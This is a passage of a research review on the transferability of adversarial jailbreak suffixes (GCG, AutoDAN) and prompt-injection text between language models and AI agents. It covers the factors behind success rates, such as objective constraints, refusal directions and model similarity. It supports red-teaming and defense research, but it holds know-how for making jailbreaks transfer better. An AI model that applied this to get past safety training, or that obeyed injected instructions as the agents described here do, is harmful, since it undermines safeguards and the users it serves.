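Getting a model to produce the opening does not guarantee a harmful answer either. *AdvPrefix* labeled 800 replies to GCG prompts by hand and found that about 90% of the attacks failed on each of the four models. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely refused but usually gave an incomplete or unrealistic answer. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would rate Gemma 2 as much more vulnerable than Llama 2, although the human labels put them about level. Inserting the opening directly into the models'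 replies, which reduces the loss to zero, eliminated outright refusals, but the failure rates stayed high.

### The prompts that a search can reach

*NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) objects that any fixed wording limits a search to a narrow subset of harmful replies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, use a similar idea to explain poor transfer. They consider three sets of prompts:

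- all the prompts that produce a harmful reply on the source model;
- the smaller set that the search can reach, given its objective;
- the prompts that work on both the source model and another model, which they call the shared region.

Prompts transfer well if most of the ones the search can reach also work on the other model. Suppose that 1,000 prompts work on the source model and 300 of them also work on a second model. A prompt picked at random from the 1,000 would transfer 30% of the time. If the search can reach only 100 of them, and only 5 of those work on the second model, the prompts it finds will transfer about 5% of the time. The second model would then look robust mainly because the search could reach so few of the shared prompts. Nobody can count these sets for a real model, so the framework can help explain transfer but can't measure it.

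Yang and colleagues argue that two unnecessary constraints push the search away from the shared region. They call the first the response pattern constraint. The source model may be ready to answer in its own words, but the objective still penalizes it for not using the prescribed ones. They define the size of this penalty as:

pattern penalty = loss of the prescribed opening − loss of the model's actual harmful reply

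Llama 3's own replies to harmless requests had losses between 0.04 and 0.24. GCG's loss on the prescribed opening stayed well above that range even after the attack had started to work, so the search was still optimizing the wording of a reply that was already harmful. When the resulting prompts worked on other models, those models often began their replies with something other than the prescribed opening.

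The second is the token tail constraint. The first few tokens of an opening may be enough to commit a model to answering, but the loss covers all of them:

loss = loss of the first few tokens + loss of the remaining tokens

The later tokens often reflect how a model formats its answers. When Yang and colleagues steered models towards a numbered list, Llama 3 and Gemma put the first heading in bold after a blank line, while Llama 2 used plain text on the next line. Suppose the first two tokens of an opening each add 0.1 to the loss and eight later ones each add 0.3. The later tokens then account for 2.4 of the total 2.6, so the search can reduce the loss most by fitting the suffix to how the source model handles details unrelated to safety.

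### Removing the constraints

Yang and colleagues removed each constraint separately and then both together. In each run they built one prompt on Llama-3-8B from 20 requests and tested it on 200. The table gives the average ASR over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Tested model | Both constraints | Tail removed | Pattern removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (source) | 31.5 ± 27.6 | 25.8 ± 19.6 | 51.0 ± 25.3 | 85.2 ± 0.3 |
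| Vicuna 7B | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 10.2 ± 3.0 | 88.1 ± 3.1 | 88.2 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5 ± 15.6 | 24.8 ± 9.8 | 87.8 ± 2.1 | 87.5 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 ± 17.9 | 35.0 ± 17.3 | 63.2 ± 15.7 | 72.2 ± 7.8 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0 ± 7.0 | 20.3 ± 11.5 | 54.0 ± 8.7 | 58.8 ± 22.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 6.0 ± 0.5 | 4.7 ± 8.1 | 21.0 ± 7.4 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 ± 3.3 | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 10.7 ± 2.5 | 13.5 ± 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.2 ± 1.6 | 4.5 ± 3.6 | 10.7 ± 9.9 |
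| Average without the source | 18.4 | 14.1 | 44.8 | 50.3 |

The pattern constraint accounts for most of the change in transfer. Removing it alone raised the average from 18.4% to 44.8%, while removing only the tail constraint did not help. With the pattern constraint removed, also removing the tail constraint made a clear difference on the source model and perhaps on Llama 2. In a related test, transfer to Llama 2 was 21% when the loss covered only the start of the opening and 2.5% when it covered the whole opening, while transfer to Qwen2 stayed at about 87%.

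These figures are imprecise because results varied widely between runs. With both constraints in place, the standard deviation on Llama 3, the source model, was almost as large as the average, so one run could have made the model look very robust and another quite weak. The increases on Vicuna and Qwen2 are far too large to be noise. The increase on Gemma is much less certain, and one or two of the three prompts may hardly have worked on it.

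The tail constraint also mattered less with a different source model. When Yang and colleagues built the prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the pattern constraint raised average transfer from 20.5% to 49.3%, and also removing the tail constraint raised it only to 49.9%. They suggest that Llama 2 already tended toward the format they had prescribed.

The experiment does not fully isolate the causes of the improvement. To remove the pattern constraint, Yang and colleagues changed both the objective and the fixed wording of the prompt, and their full method puts the generated text before the request instead of after it. Some of the improvement may come from the new wording, which could be persuasive by itself on a weakly defended model. Testing that wording without any generated text would help separate the two effects, but the ablation does not include this test. The baseline already used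 "Here is" for Llama 3 and "Sure, here" for Llama 2, so the improvement does not come from correcting a badly chosen first word.

### Why strongly defended models still resist

Removing both constraints raised average transfer from 30% to 77% on Vicuna, Qwen2, GPT-3.5 and Yi, but only from 3% to 15% on Llama 2, GPT-4 and Gemma. The prompts worked on 85% of requests on Llama 3 itself, so a weak attack doesn't explain the low transfer to those last three models. The framework is compatible with two explanations. Few prompts may work on both Llama 3 and those three models, or the search may still miss most of the prompts that do.

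Transfer between the two Llama models was also uneven. Prompts built on Llama 3 succeeded on 21.0% of requests when used on Llama 2, while prompts built on Llama 2 succeeded on only 5.2% when used on Llama 3. The set of prompts that work on both models is the same in either direction. It may make up a smaller share of the prompts that work on Llama 2, or the search on Llama 2 may tend to end up outside it.

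In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that suffixes overfit the source model's weights. They deleted each part of a prompt in turn and measured how much this changed the model's prediction of a word describing the prompt's intent. In one example, a GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on its source, Llama-2-7B-Chat, leaving little for the words that revealed the harmful request. On the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the suffix accounted for only 35%. Swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its share on the source model to 40%, so the effect depended on the exact order of the tokens as well as on the weights. These single examples do not prove that the lost influence makes a prompt fail.

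*Snare* (2026) provides some further evidence of overfitting. Suffixes that worked on a model failed after the researchers added a small set of trained weights to it. But the weights were part of a defense against such attacks, so the result does not show that any small change would have the same effect.

Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because some suffixes fail on a close relative of their source model but succeed on a less strongly defended one. Lin and colleagues built GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and report an ASR of 1.4% on Llama-2-13B-Chat but 92.3% on Vicuna-13B. Both 13B models derive from Llama 2, but Vicuna has much weaker safety training. The judge only looked for refusal phrases, so 92.3% is probably too high, but the gap is still very large. A weakly defended model may have so many working prompts that even a search run on a different model finds one. Transfer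 also depends on the request and on the individual suffix, according to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), so two prompts from the same source model can transfer very differently.

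## How often do these prompts work on other models?

Published transfer rates range from 0% to nearly 100%, depending largely on the model tested. Prompts built on one open model have often worked on other weakly defended open models and, in 2023, on some commercial chatbots. They have mostly failed on open models with stronger safety training. In a 2026 test on AI agents, they almost always failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

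### The 2023 results

The first transfer figures for commercial chatbots are now history, since newer models have replaced all the ones in the tests. Zou and colleagues ran GCG twice with Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B as joint source models, and once with two Guanaco models added. They also joined the three suffixes into a fourth, longer one. The table shows the ASR on 388 new requests:

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
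|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success with any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row has the highest rates because trying several suffixes raises the success rate even when each one is mediocre. For example, four suffixes that each work on 30% of requests, independently of one another, would together work on 76%. On GPT-4, the suffixes often worked on the same requests. If their successes had been independent, the three suffixes in the middle rows would have worked on about 65% of requests, but all four together worked on only 46.9%.

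PaLM 2's figures are not comparable with the others. Its replies varied from one attempt to the next, so Zou and colleagues collected eight for each request and counted a success if any was harmful. A 5% chance of a harmful reply on each attempt would produce a success rate of about 34%.

Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but made little difference on Claude 2. Some of the increase on Claude 1 could be luck, because there was only one run on the four-model set. Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which often responded to the longer text by asking for clarification.

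Zou and colleagues also report rates close to 100% on several open models that they had not used as sources. These are the best results from three suffixes, and some of the models often complied without one. Pythia-12B, for example, complied with 84% of plain requests in tests by Zhu and colleagues, so a suffix could raise that rate by at most 16 percentage points.

A longer search did not always improve transfer. In the run on four source models, average transfer to the commercial models rose for roughly the first half of the 500 rounds and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models did not get worse. Zou and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of overfitting.

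Later in 2023, Zhu and colleagues compared AutoDAN with GCG using Vicuna-7B as the only source model. They tested the prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which checks both the prompt and the reply with its own filters. The rates below are shares of all the prompts they sent:

| Stage | GCG | GCG with a readability term | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the prompt filter | 90.0% | 85.6% | 79.4% |
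| Also succeeded on GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 12.2% | 66.1% |
| Also succeeded on GPT-4 | 0% | 5.0% | 29.4% |

Azure's prompt filter stopped more of AutoDAN's prompts than GCG's, so the prompt filter does not explain AutoDAN's advantage. Of the prompts that reached GPT-3.5, about 83% of AutoDAN's succeeded, compared with 19% of GCG's. The filter on replies then blocked some of the successful attacks, leaving AutoDAN with a success rate of 58.9% on GPT-3.5 and 28.9% on GPT-4.

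These rates are probably too high, because the paper's default judge counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Zhu and colleagues checked that judge against human labels on 200 replies from each model, all to AutoDAN prompts. The success rate on GPT-3.5 was 73.0% according to the judge and 56.8% according to the human labels. On GPT-4, the rates were 23.5% and 10.5%. If the judge overcounted by the same proportion in the main experiment, AutoDAN's true rate on GPT-4 was closer to 13% than 29%. That would still be higher than GCG's rate, which was zero under the same lenient judge.

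### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested how well such suffixes transfer to 13 open models. The final version appeared in August 2025, after a 2024 version titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

Six of the 13 models had safety training based on preferences, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. These were Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Gemma (2B and 7B) and two versions of Starling-7B. The other seven, from the Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala, MPT and OpenChat families, had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies.

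Meade and colleagues used three of the source sets from the 2023 work: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna models plus both Guanaco models. They built three suffixes on each set, allowing up to 24 hours per search. They then tested each suffix on the same 25 requests used to build it, so a failure could not come from a change of request. They used Llama Guard, a model Meta trained to recognize harmful text, to judge the replies. On a sample of 256 replies, its agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

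In their 2024 paper, Meade and colleagues reported the gain in ASR over the plain requests and counted any negative result as 0. The average gain was close to zero on all six preference-trained models, whichever source set they used. It was exactly zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling, which means that none of the suffixes raised ASR on those models, since there were no negative values to cancel out a gain.

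Results on the other models were mixed. Suffixes from two of the three source sets had some success on MPT-7B, and suffixes built only on Vicuna models had some success on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. But OpenChat-3.5 resisted the suffixes despite having no preference training, so preference training does not perfectly separate the models that resist from those that don't.

Meade and colleagues also built suffixes on the six preference-trained models themselves, in case Vicuna was just a poor source for attacking Llama 2 or Gemma. They used each model alone and three pairs from the same family, and none of these nine source sets produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Belonging to the same family is evidently not enough, since suffixes built on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B and vice versa. In 2023, by contrast, Zou and colleagues had found that suffixes built on Vicuna-7B nearly always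 worked on larger Vicuna models.

Some of these suffixes barely worked even on their source models. On Llama-2-13B, the average gain from its own three suffixes was 4 percentage points. Two of the three obtained no harmful replies, so the third must have worked on about three requests in 25. We can learn little from testing whether such suffixes transfer to Llama-2-7B, because they rarely worked on the source model.

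The fine-tuned models were much easier to attack, even when they seemed safe. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, to imitate replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The new model complied with only 0.2% of plain requests on average across five test sets. After 100 rounds of GCG, its ASR had risen by at least 40 points, while that of Llama-2-7B-Chat had not risen at all. Suffixes built on other models also transferred more often to fine-tuned models in general.

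Preference training may not fully explain this difference. When Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one dataset using each method, the two versions were about equally easy to attack. They suspect that the model was too small or had too little data for preference training to work properly.

They also tried two attacks that use no gradients: Liu and colleagues' genetic AutoDAN, and BEAST, which extends a prompt with tokens to which the source model assigns high probability. Both transferred inconsistently and did especially badly on the preference-trained models. Neither result tests the claim that the gradient-based AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues transfers better than GCG. Both attacks were also weaker in these reruns than originally published. On Vicuna-7B, their source model, the success rate was 47% instead of 98% for the genetic AutoDAN and 33% instead of 95% for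 BEAST.

### AI agents in 2026

Transfer figures for newer models come from a different kind of attack, called prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as a message, hoping the agent will obey it instead of the user. AI agents carry out tasks with tools such as email and online banking.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to add 15 tokens before and 15 after such an instruction. They generated the tokens using Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tested them on seven other models. Their test environment, AgentDojo, simulates office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. An attack counts as successful only if the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending a particular email. A program checks this,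 so no judge has to interpret the reply.

Some of the attack text targeted a single task, while the rest came from searches over 18 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. For the transfer test, Hofer and colleagues chose 20 combinations on which the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. They ran the search four times with different random starts and tried each result six times. The average success rates were:

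| Tested model | Text built for one task | Text built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the text built for one task kept 35% to 40% of its original success rate, and the text built for many tasks kept 47% to 76%. Outside the family, the only result above 2% was 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. That result comes from four separately built pieces of text, so one unusually good piece could account for most of it.

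These transfer rates are probably higher than an unselected set of cases would give, because Hofer and colleagues chose cases where the attack had worked. This choice ruled out the problem that affected Llama-2-13B, where the suffixes had little success to transfer. Across all 80 combinations in the wider study, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B only 23% to 24% of the time, and GCG text built on open models succeeded on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time.

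The table also does not subtract a baseline. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction with no added text worked about 25% of the time in team chat and 20% in banking, but almost never in the other two settings. The larger Qwen models may also have obeyed some instructions without GCG. Transfer within the Qwen family could therefore be weaker than it appears, although subtracting a baseline could only lower the rates for GPT-5 and Claude further.

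GPT-5 is more vulnerable to prompt injection than these low rates suggest. Hofer and colleagues attacked it directly with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which one language model writes prompts and revises them based on how the tested model responds. TAP succeeded in about 5% of attempts. With text built for many tasks, it worked on 30% of the combinations at least once over four separate searches. A tester who relied only on transferred GCG text would have missed most of these weaknesses.

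Prompt injection is also a different test from asking a chatbot for harmful content. The hidden instruction may ask for something ordinary, and the agent fails by obeying the attacker instead of the user. For the attack to succeed, the agent must also call the right tool with the right details, which is harder than starting a reply with a few agreeable words. The study is still good evidence that GCG text can be specific to a model family, but its percentages do not estimate how often a GCG suffix would get a harmful answer from the same models.

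### Why the studies disagree

One later chatbot study did find notable transfer. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) built GCG prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested 200 prompts for each type of attack. GCG succeeded 9% of the time on Llama 2 and 7.5% on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4. The researchers conclude that the suffixes exploit weaknesses shared by many models.

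The paper leaves open the possibility that the prompts transfer to GPT-4, but it is much weaker evidence than the tests on 13 open models. It gives two different figures for GCG on GPT-3.5, 0.5% in one table and 15.5% in another, and it does not subtract the success rate of the plain requests from its results. GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the tested models. Its judgments on GCG replies agreed with human ones 90% to 100% of the time, but every agreement rate in the paper is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the check used very few replies.

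Lenient judging explains only part of the wider disagreement. In Zhu and colleagues' check, judging success by searching for refusal phrases more than doubled the apparent success rate on GPT-4, so older figures probably overstate transfer. But Meade and colleagues repeated part of Zou and colleagues' 2023 experiment with the original type of judge, using random requests from the same dataset, 500 rounds of GCG and the best result from three suffixes. They got rates similar to the original ones on Vicuna, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B, and no transfer to Llama-2-7B. They conclude that the two papers disagree mainly because theirs tested a wider range of models.

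Longer searches could also have lowered some of the transfer rates. In their main experiments, Meade and colleagues ran the searches for about 1,730 rounds on average, more than three times as long as in 2023. Zou and colleagues had seen transfer decline late in a 500-round run, so the extra rounds might have made the suffixes fit their source models too closely. However, suffixes from the rerun's shorter searches did not transfer to Llama 2 either.

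OpenAI may have patched GPT-4 between studies, which could explain some of the differences in results. Zou and colleagues tested a version from March 2023, found success rates of around 30% for single suffixes, and told OpenAI about their findings before publishing. Zhu and colleagues got 0% with GCG a few months later, and Meade and colleagues also found little transfer. However, Zhu and colleagues also used only one source model and a service with extra filters, so their result doesn't show whether a patch lowered the rate. Meade and colleagues leave commercial models out of their main analysis because outsiders cannot see such changes or filters.

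Patches can't explain the failures on open models, because anyone can download and test the same weights. They also don't explain why transfer to GPT-3.5 lasted longer, since Meade and colleagues reproduced it.

Weak results on the source model explain some failures but not the main pattern. They make it hard to interpret the tests between the two Llama 2 models and the reruns of BEAST and the genetic AutoDAN. But suffixes built on Vicuna worked well enough to transfer to several fine-tuned models, and still failed on preference-trained ones. Hofer and colleagues used only cases with some success on the source model and found very little transfer outside the Qwen family.

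Most of the disagreement therefore most likely comes from which models each study tested and how it combined results across suffixes. Zou and colleagues highlighted open models that were mostly easy targets, and they either reported results for the best suffix or counted a success if any suffix worked. Meade and colleagues included six harder targets and averaged over suffixes. Yang and colleagues' later attack, which removed two constraints on the reply, transferred much better overall, but its success still differed widely between weakly and strongly defended models.

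Part of the dispute is about the word "universal". Meade and colleagues used it in their 2024 title to mean that a suffix works on many models, but they found that many suffixes work on many requests. On four fine-tuned models, suffixes built from 25 requests gave even larger gains on 25 new ones.

Meade and colleagues argue that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, though they do not deny that such suffixes exist. They use "reliably" to mean in most runs and "consistently" to mean on most other models. A suffix that worked on five of twelve other models would not count as transferring consistently, but it would still be a serious problem for the developers of those five.

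The small number of runs also limits what their experiment can rule out. They built nine suffixes on the source sets from 2023. If one run in three produced a suffix that worked on Llama-2-7B, all nine would fail less than 3% of the time, but if only one in ten did, all nine would fail 39% of the time.

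## What predicts whether a prompt will transfer?

A prompt is more likely to transfer if it works strongly on its source model and if the tested model resembles the source and is easy to attack in general. Successful suffixes also shift a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with refusal. Most of the evidence for these factors is correlational. In the few experiments that deliberately changed a factor, either the effect was small or something else changed at the same time.

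### The refusal direction

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat a list of 2,000 numbers as a point in 2,000-dimensional space, which lets them measure distances and directions between activations.

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues used this to find a direction that corresponds to refusal. They took the activations at the last token of many harmful and harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

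refusal direction = mean activations for harmful requests − mean activations for harmless requests

Each layer has its own version of the refusal direction, and researchers use the one that changes the model's behavior most effectively. Adding this direction to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model refuse fewer harmful ones. These interventions show that the direction helps control refusal and does not just accompany it, but they did not test whether prompts transfer.

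In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (revised in 2026), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used the refusal direction to study why some suffixes work more widely than others. They calculated three quantities for each pair of request and suffix. Refusal connectivity is how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction. Suffix push is how much the suffix weakens that activation. Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction.

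refusal connectivity = a · r

suffix push = a · r − b · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (b − a) that is at right angles to r

Suppose that activations had only two dimensions and that the refusal direction was r = (1, 0). If the activations were a = (5, 2) for the plain request and b = (1, 5) for the request with the suffix, the refusal connectivity would be 5. The suffix would reduce the first coordinate from 5 to 1, a push of 4, and raise the second from 2 to 5, an orthogonal shift of 3.

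### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Ball and colleagues ran GCG on four models: Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they combined 100 harmful requests with 100 random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of them agreed with it 98.65% of the time.

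Nearly all of these tests ran suffixes on their source model, so they show what helps a suffix work on new requests, which may differ from what helps it work on new models. Only a smaller analysis tested suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen and from Qwen on Llama 3.2, with 9,900 combinations in each direction.

The table shows how each quantity was related to success in a regression that included all three. A coefficient of 1 means that raising the quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 when the other two are at their averages.

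| Quantity | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the factor most consistently related to success. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. Orthogonal shift matters less, and the sign of its relationship with success differs between models. *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions* (LeVi, Himelstein et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern during the search itself. GCG kept moving Llama 2's activations in nearly the same direction, further and further from refusal.

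The opposite signs for connectivity and push may arise because success depends only on the refusal activation that remains once the suffix is in place. This remainder is connectivity minus push, so higher connectivity would lower the odds of success and a larger push would raise them, as the table shows.

This also limits how useful push is as a predictor. A tester can calculate it only after adding the suffix, from activations that the model produces just before it replies. By then, a model with little refusal activation left is probably about to comply. Push is therefore more useful for explaining how a successful suffix works than for predicting which suffix will succeed. Outsiders also cannot calculate it for a closed model.

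Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix built for one would work on the other. Ball and colleagues measured similarity in two ways on each of the four models. It never explained more than 4.8% of the variation in success, and in six of the eight analyses it explained less than 1%. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes. Some suffixes also transferred widely, and a few worked on other requests despite failing on the one they were built for.

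Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked more often on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2, where successes were too rare for the regression to show any significant effect. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama 3.2 has stronger safety training than Qwen. A well-defended source model might produce suffixes that transfer better, but this comparison cannot establish that, because Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes and may be vulnerable to more suffixes whatever their source.

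### Changing the request or the suffix

To test whether higher connectivity makes a request harder to attack, Ball and colleagues first had Vicuna rephrase each request in ten ways. Versions with lower connectivity were slightly easier to attack. The correlation between the change in connectivity and the change in success rate was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which corresponds to less than 1% and about 3% of the variation. The instructions also allowed Vicuna to put a request in a hypothetical scenario, which could make it easier to attack for other reasons.

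They then changed GCG's objective on Llama 3.2 to reward a larger push. The best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and the strongest settings lowered it. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000 at best. Choosing the best of several settings exaggerates such gains a little. Both tests optimized and tested suffixes on the same model, so neither shows that more push would help a suffix transfer.

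### Strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He studied transfer between models on a much larger scale in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, making 380 pairs, counting each direction separately. They applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model.

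A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on the first model is its average score over the ten replies. It succeeds on the second model if its highest score there is at least 0.5. One score of 0.9 and nine scores of 0 would therefore give a prompt a strength of only 0.09 on the first model, but would count as a success on the second.

Measuring how similar two models are is harder, because their activations may have different lengths and there is no reason for the individual numbers to correspond. Angell and colleagues instead check whether the same prompts lie close together in both models. Here is a small example with four prompts, in which each prompt has one nearest neighbor:

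| Prompt | Nearest neighbor in model A | Nearest neighbor in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Tax question | Rent question | Bread recipe |
| Rent question | Tax question | Tax question |

Each model has four links, each from a prompt to its neighbor. Three links appear in both models and each model has one of its own, so there are five distinct links. The similarity is the number of shared links divided by the number of distinct links, or 3/5 = 0.6. The actual measure uses 10,000 prompts and the 100 nearest neighbors of each. All the prompts are harmless, so that the measure does not simply reflect how the models refuse.

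The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was predictable for every highly similar pair and for some dissimilar pairs. The relationship between similarity and predictability was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues measure how predictable transfer is by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the second. This chance can be high even when few prompts transfer. If only 100 of the 10,329 prompts worked on the second model, and they were the 100 strongest on the first, it would be 100% even though only about 1% of the prompts worked. Angell and colleagues also average the two directions for each pair of models, which hides any asymmetry like the one between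 Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

Most of the prompts were not built using gradients. Only two of the 33 strategies use GCG suffixes, which come from a fixed benchmark rather than new searches on the 20 models. The others include role-play, persuasion and encoded requests. A model can answer an encoded request only if it can decode it, so part of the relationship may come from skills that similar models share rather than from similar weaknesses in their safety training.

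Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless requests. In all three pairs they tried, the two models became more similar and transfer to the imitated model increased. This is better evidence that similarity aids transfer than the correlation alone. But imitation changes both how a model behaves and how it represents text, so the experiment does not show which change increased transfer.

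### Does similarity predict transfer for GCG prompts?

For gradient-built prompts, the evidence on whether similarity between models predicts transfer is mixed. Tan, Zhe and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that GCG prompts built on a model transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than prompts built on unrelated models did. Both sets of prompts were tested on the same models, so the general weakness of those models cannot explain the difference.

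In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used GCG on models that process both images and text. They built each suffix on two of these models and tried it on 14 others, without images. A single suffix's success rate could range from 0% to 100% depending on the tested model. Success rates tended to be higher on models that contained the same language model as the sources, while sharing an image component made little difference.

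*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity with GCG transfer for pairs drawn from about a dozen open models. Within a family, the rank correlation between the two was 0.91, where 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by similarity and by transfer gave the same order. Across families it was −0.34, a weak tendency for more similar pairs to have less transfer. Three other measures of similarity also gave positive correlations within families and negative ones across them.

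A tester therefore cannot assume that prompts will transfer better to unrelated models that are more similar to the source. One possible reason is that models from different developers differ more in how well they resist attacks, which could outweigh any effect of similarity. The number of models is also small, and each one appears in many pairs.

Wertheizer and colleagues also tried to reduce transfer by training models to represent harmful requests differently from another model. The success rate of transferred GCG prompts fell to 1.1% or less on all five models they defended, including Mistral 7B, which had started at 36%. The training also pushed the models towards refusal, which makes the result weaker evidence that similarity causes transfer.

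When the researchers removed only the part of the method that reduced similarity, transfer to Mistral still fell to zero. Mistral's similarity to the other model on harmful requests was then 0.58, compared with 0.28 under the full method. Reducing similarity was therefore not necessary to stop these attacks. It mainly helped limit a side effect, since refusals of difficult but harmless requests rose by 32 percentage points without it and by 4 with it.

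### Similar inside, or similar in behavior?

Two models can respond identically to a prompt even if their activations look completely different. Gupta and colleagues prove this for a simple kind of network. Suppose a network turns an input x into activations φ(x) and then multiplies them by weights w:

output = w · φ(x)

Now suppose a second network has the opposite sign for every activation and weight. Its output is (−w) · (−φ(x)), which equals the first network's output for every input, so any change to the input has the same effect on both networks. But adding a vector d directly to the activations changes the first output by w · d and the second by −w · d.

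GCG suffixes are changes to the input, so they can transfer between models that represent text differently, provided the models respond to them in the same way. Similar activations may still help predict transfer, because models with similar training tend to resemble each other internally and in their behavior. But no two separately trained chatbots behave identically, so the proof shows only that transfer between models with different representations is possible, not how often it happens.

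Testers can also compare models by their replies, which doesn't require access to activations. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) did this with 79 models in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. Models that gave similar replies to the same prompts tended to have similar overall attack success rates, even when the prompts were harmless. This helps to estimate how vulnerable a new model is, but they did not test whether individual prompts transfer.

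### Older theories from image models

Ball and colleagues summarize two of several explanations for transfer from earlier research on image classifiers. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that different models learn similar "non-robust features", patterns that help classify images but that an attacker can easily alter. An attack that exploits such a pattern should work on any model that relies on it. The same year, Demontis and colleagues linked transfer to the models' complexity and to how closely their gradients align. If two models' gradients point in similar directions, a small change that raises the loss on one will usually raise it on the other.

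Under the shared-features theory, transfer is a sign that models have a common flaw. Gradient alignment is closer to a measure of how similar two models are near a particular input. It may also matter less for GCG than for image attacks, because GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates.

A third theory concerns decision boundaries, the borders between inputs that a model treats differently. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), Katzir and Elovici point out that an altered image fools two classifiers only if the alteration crosses a boundary in both. Earlier researchers had objected that similar boundaries cannot explain why transfer often works better from one model to another than in reverse, since similarity is the same in both directions. Katzir and Elovici reply that transfer depends on where each boundary lies relative to the individual image.

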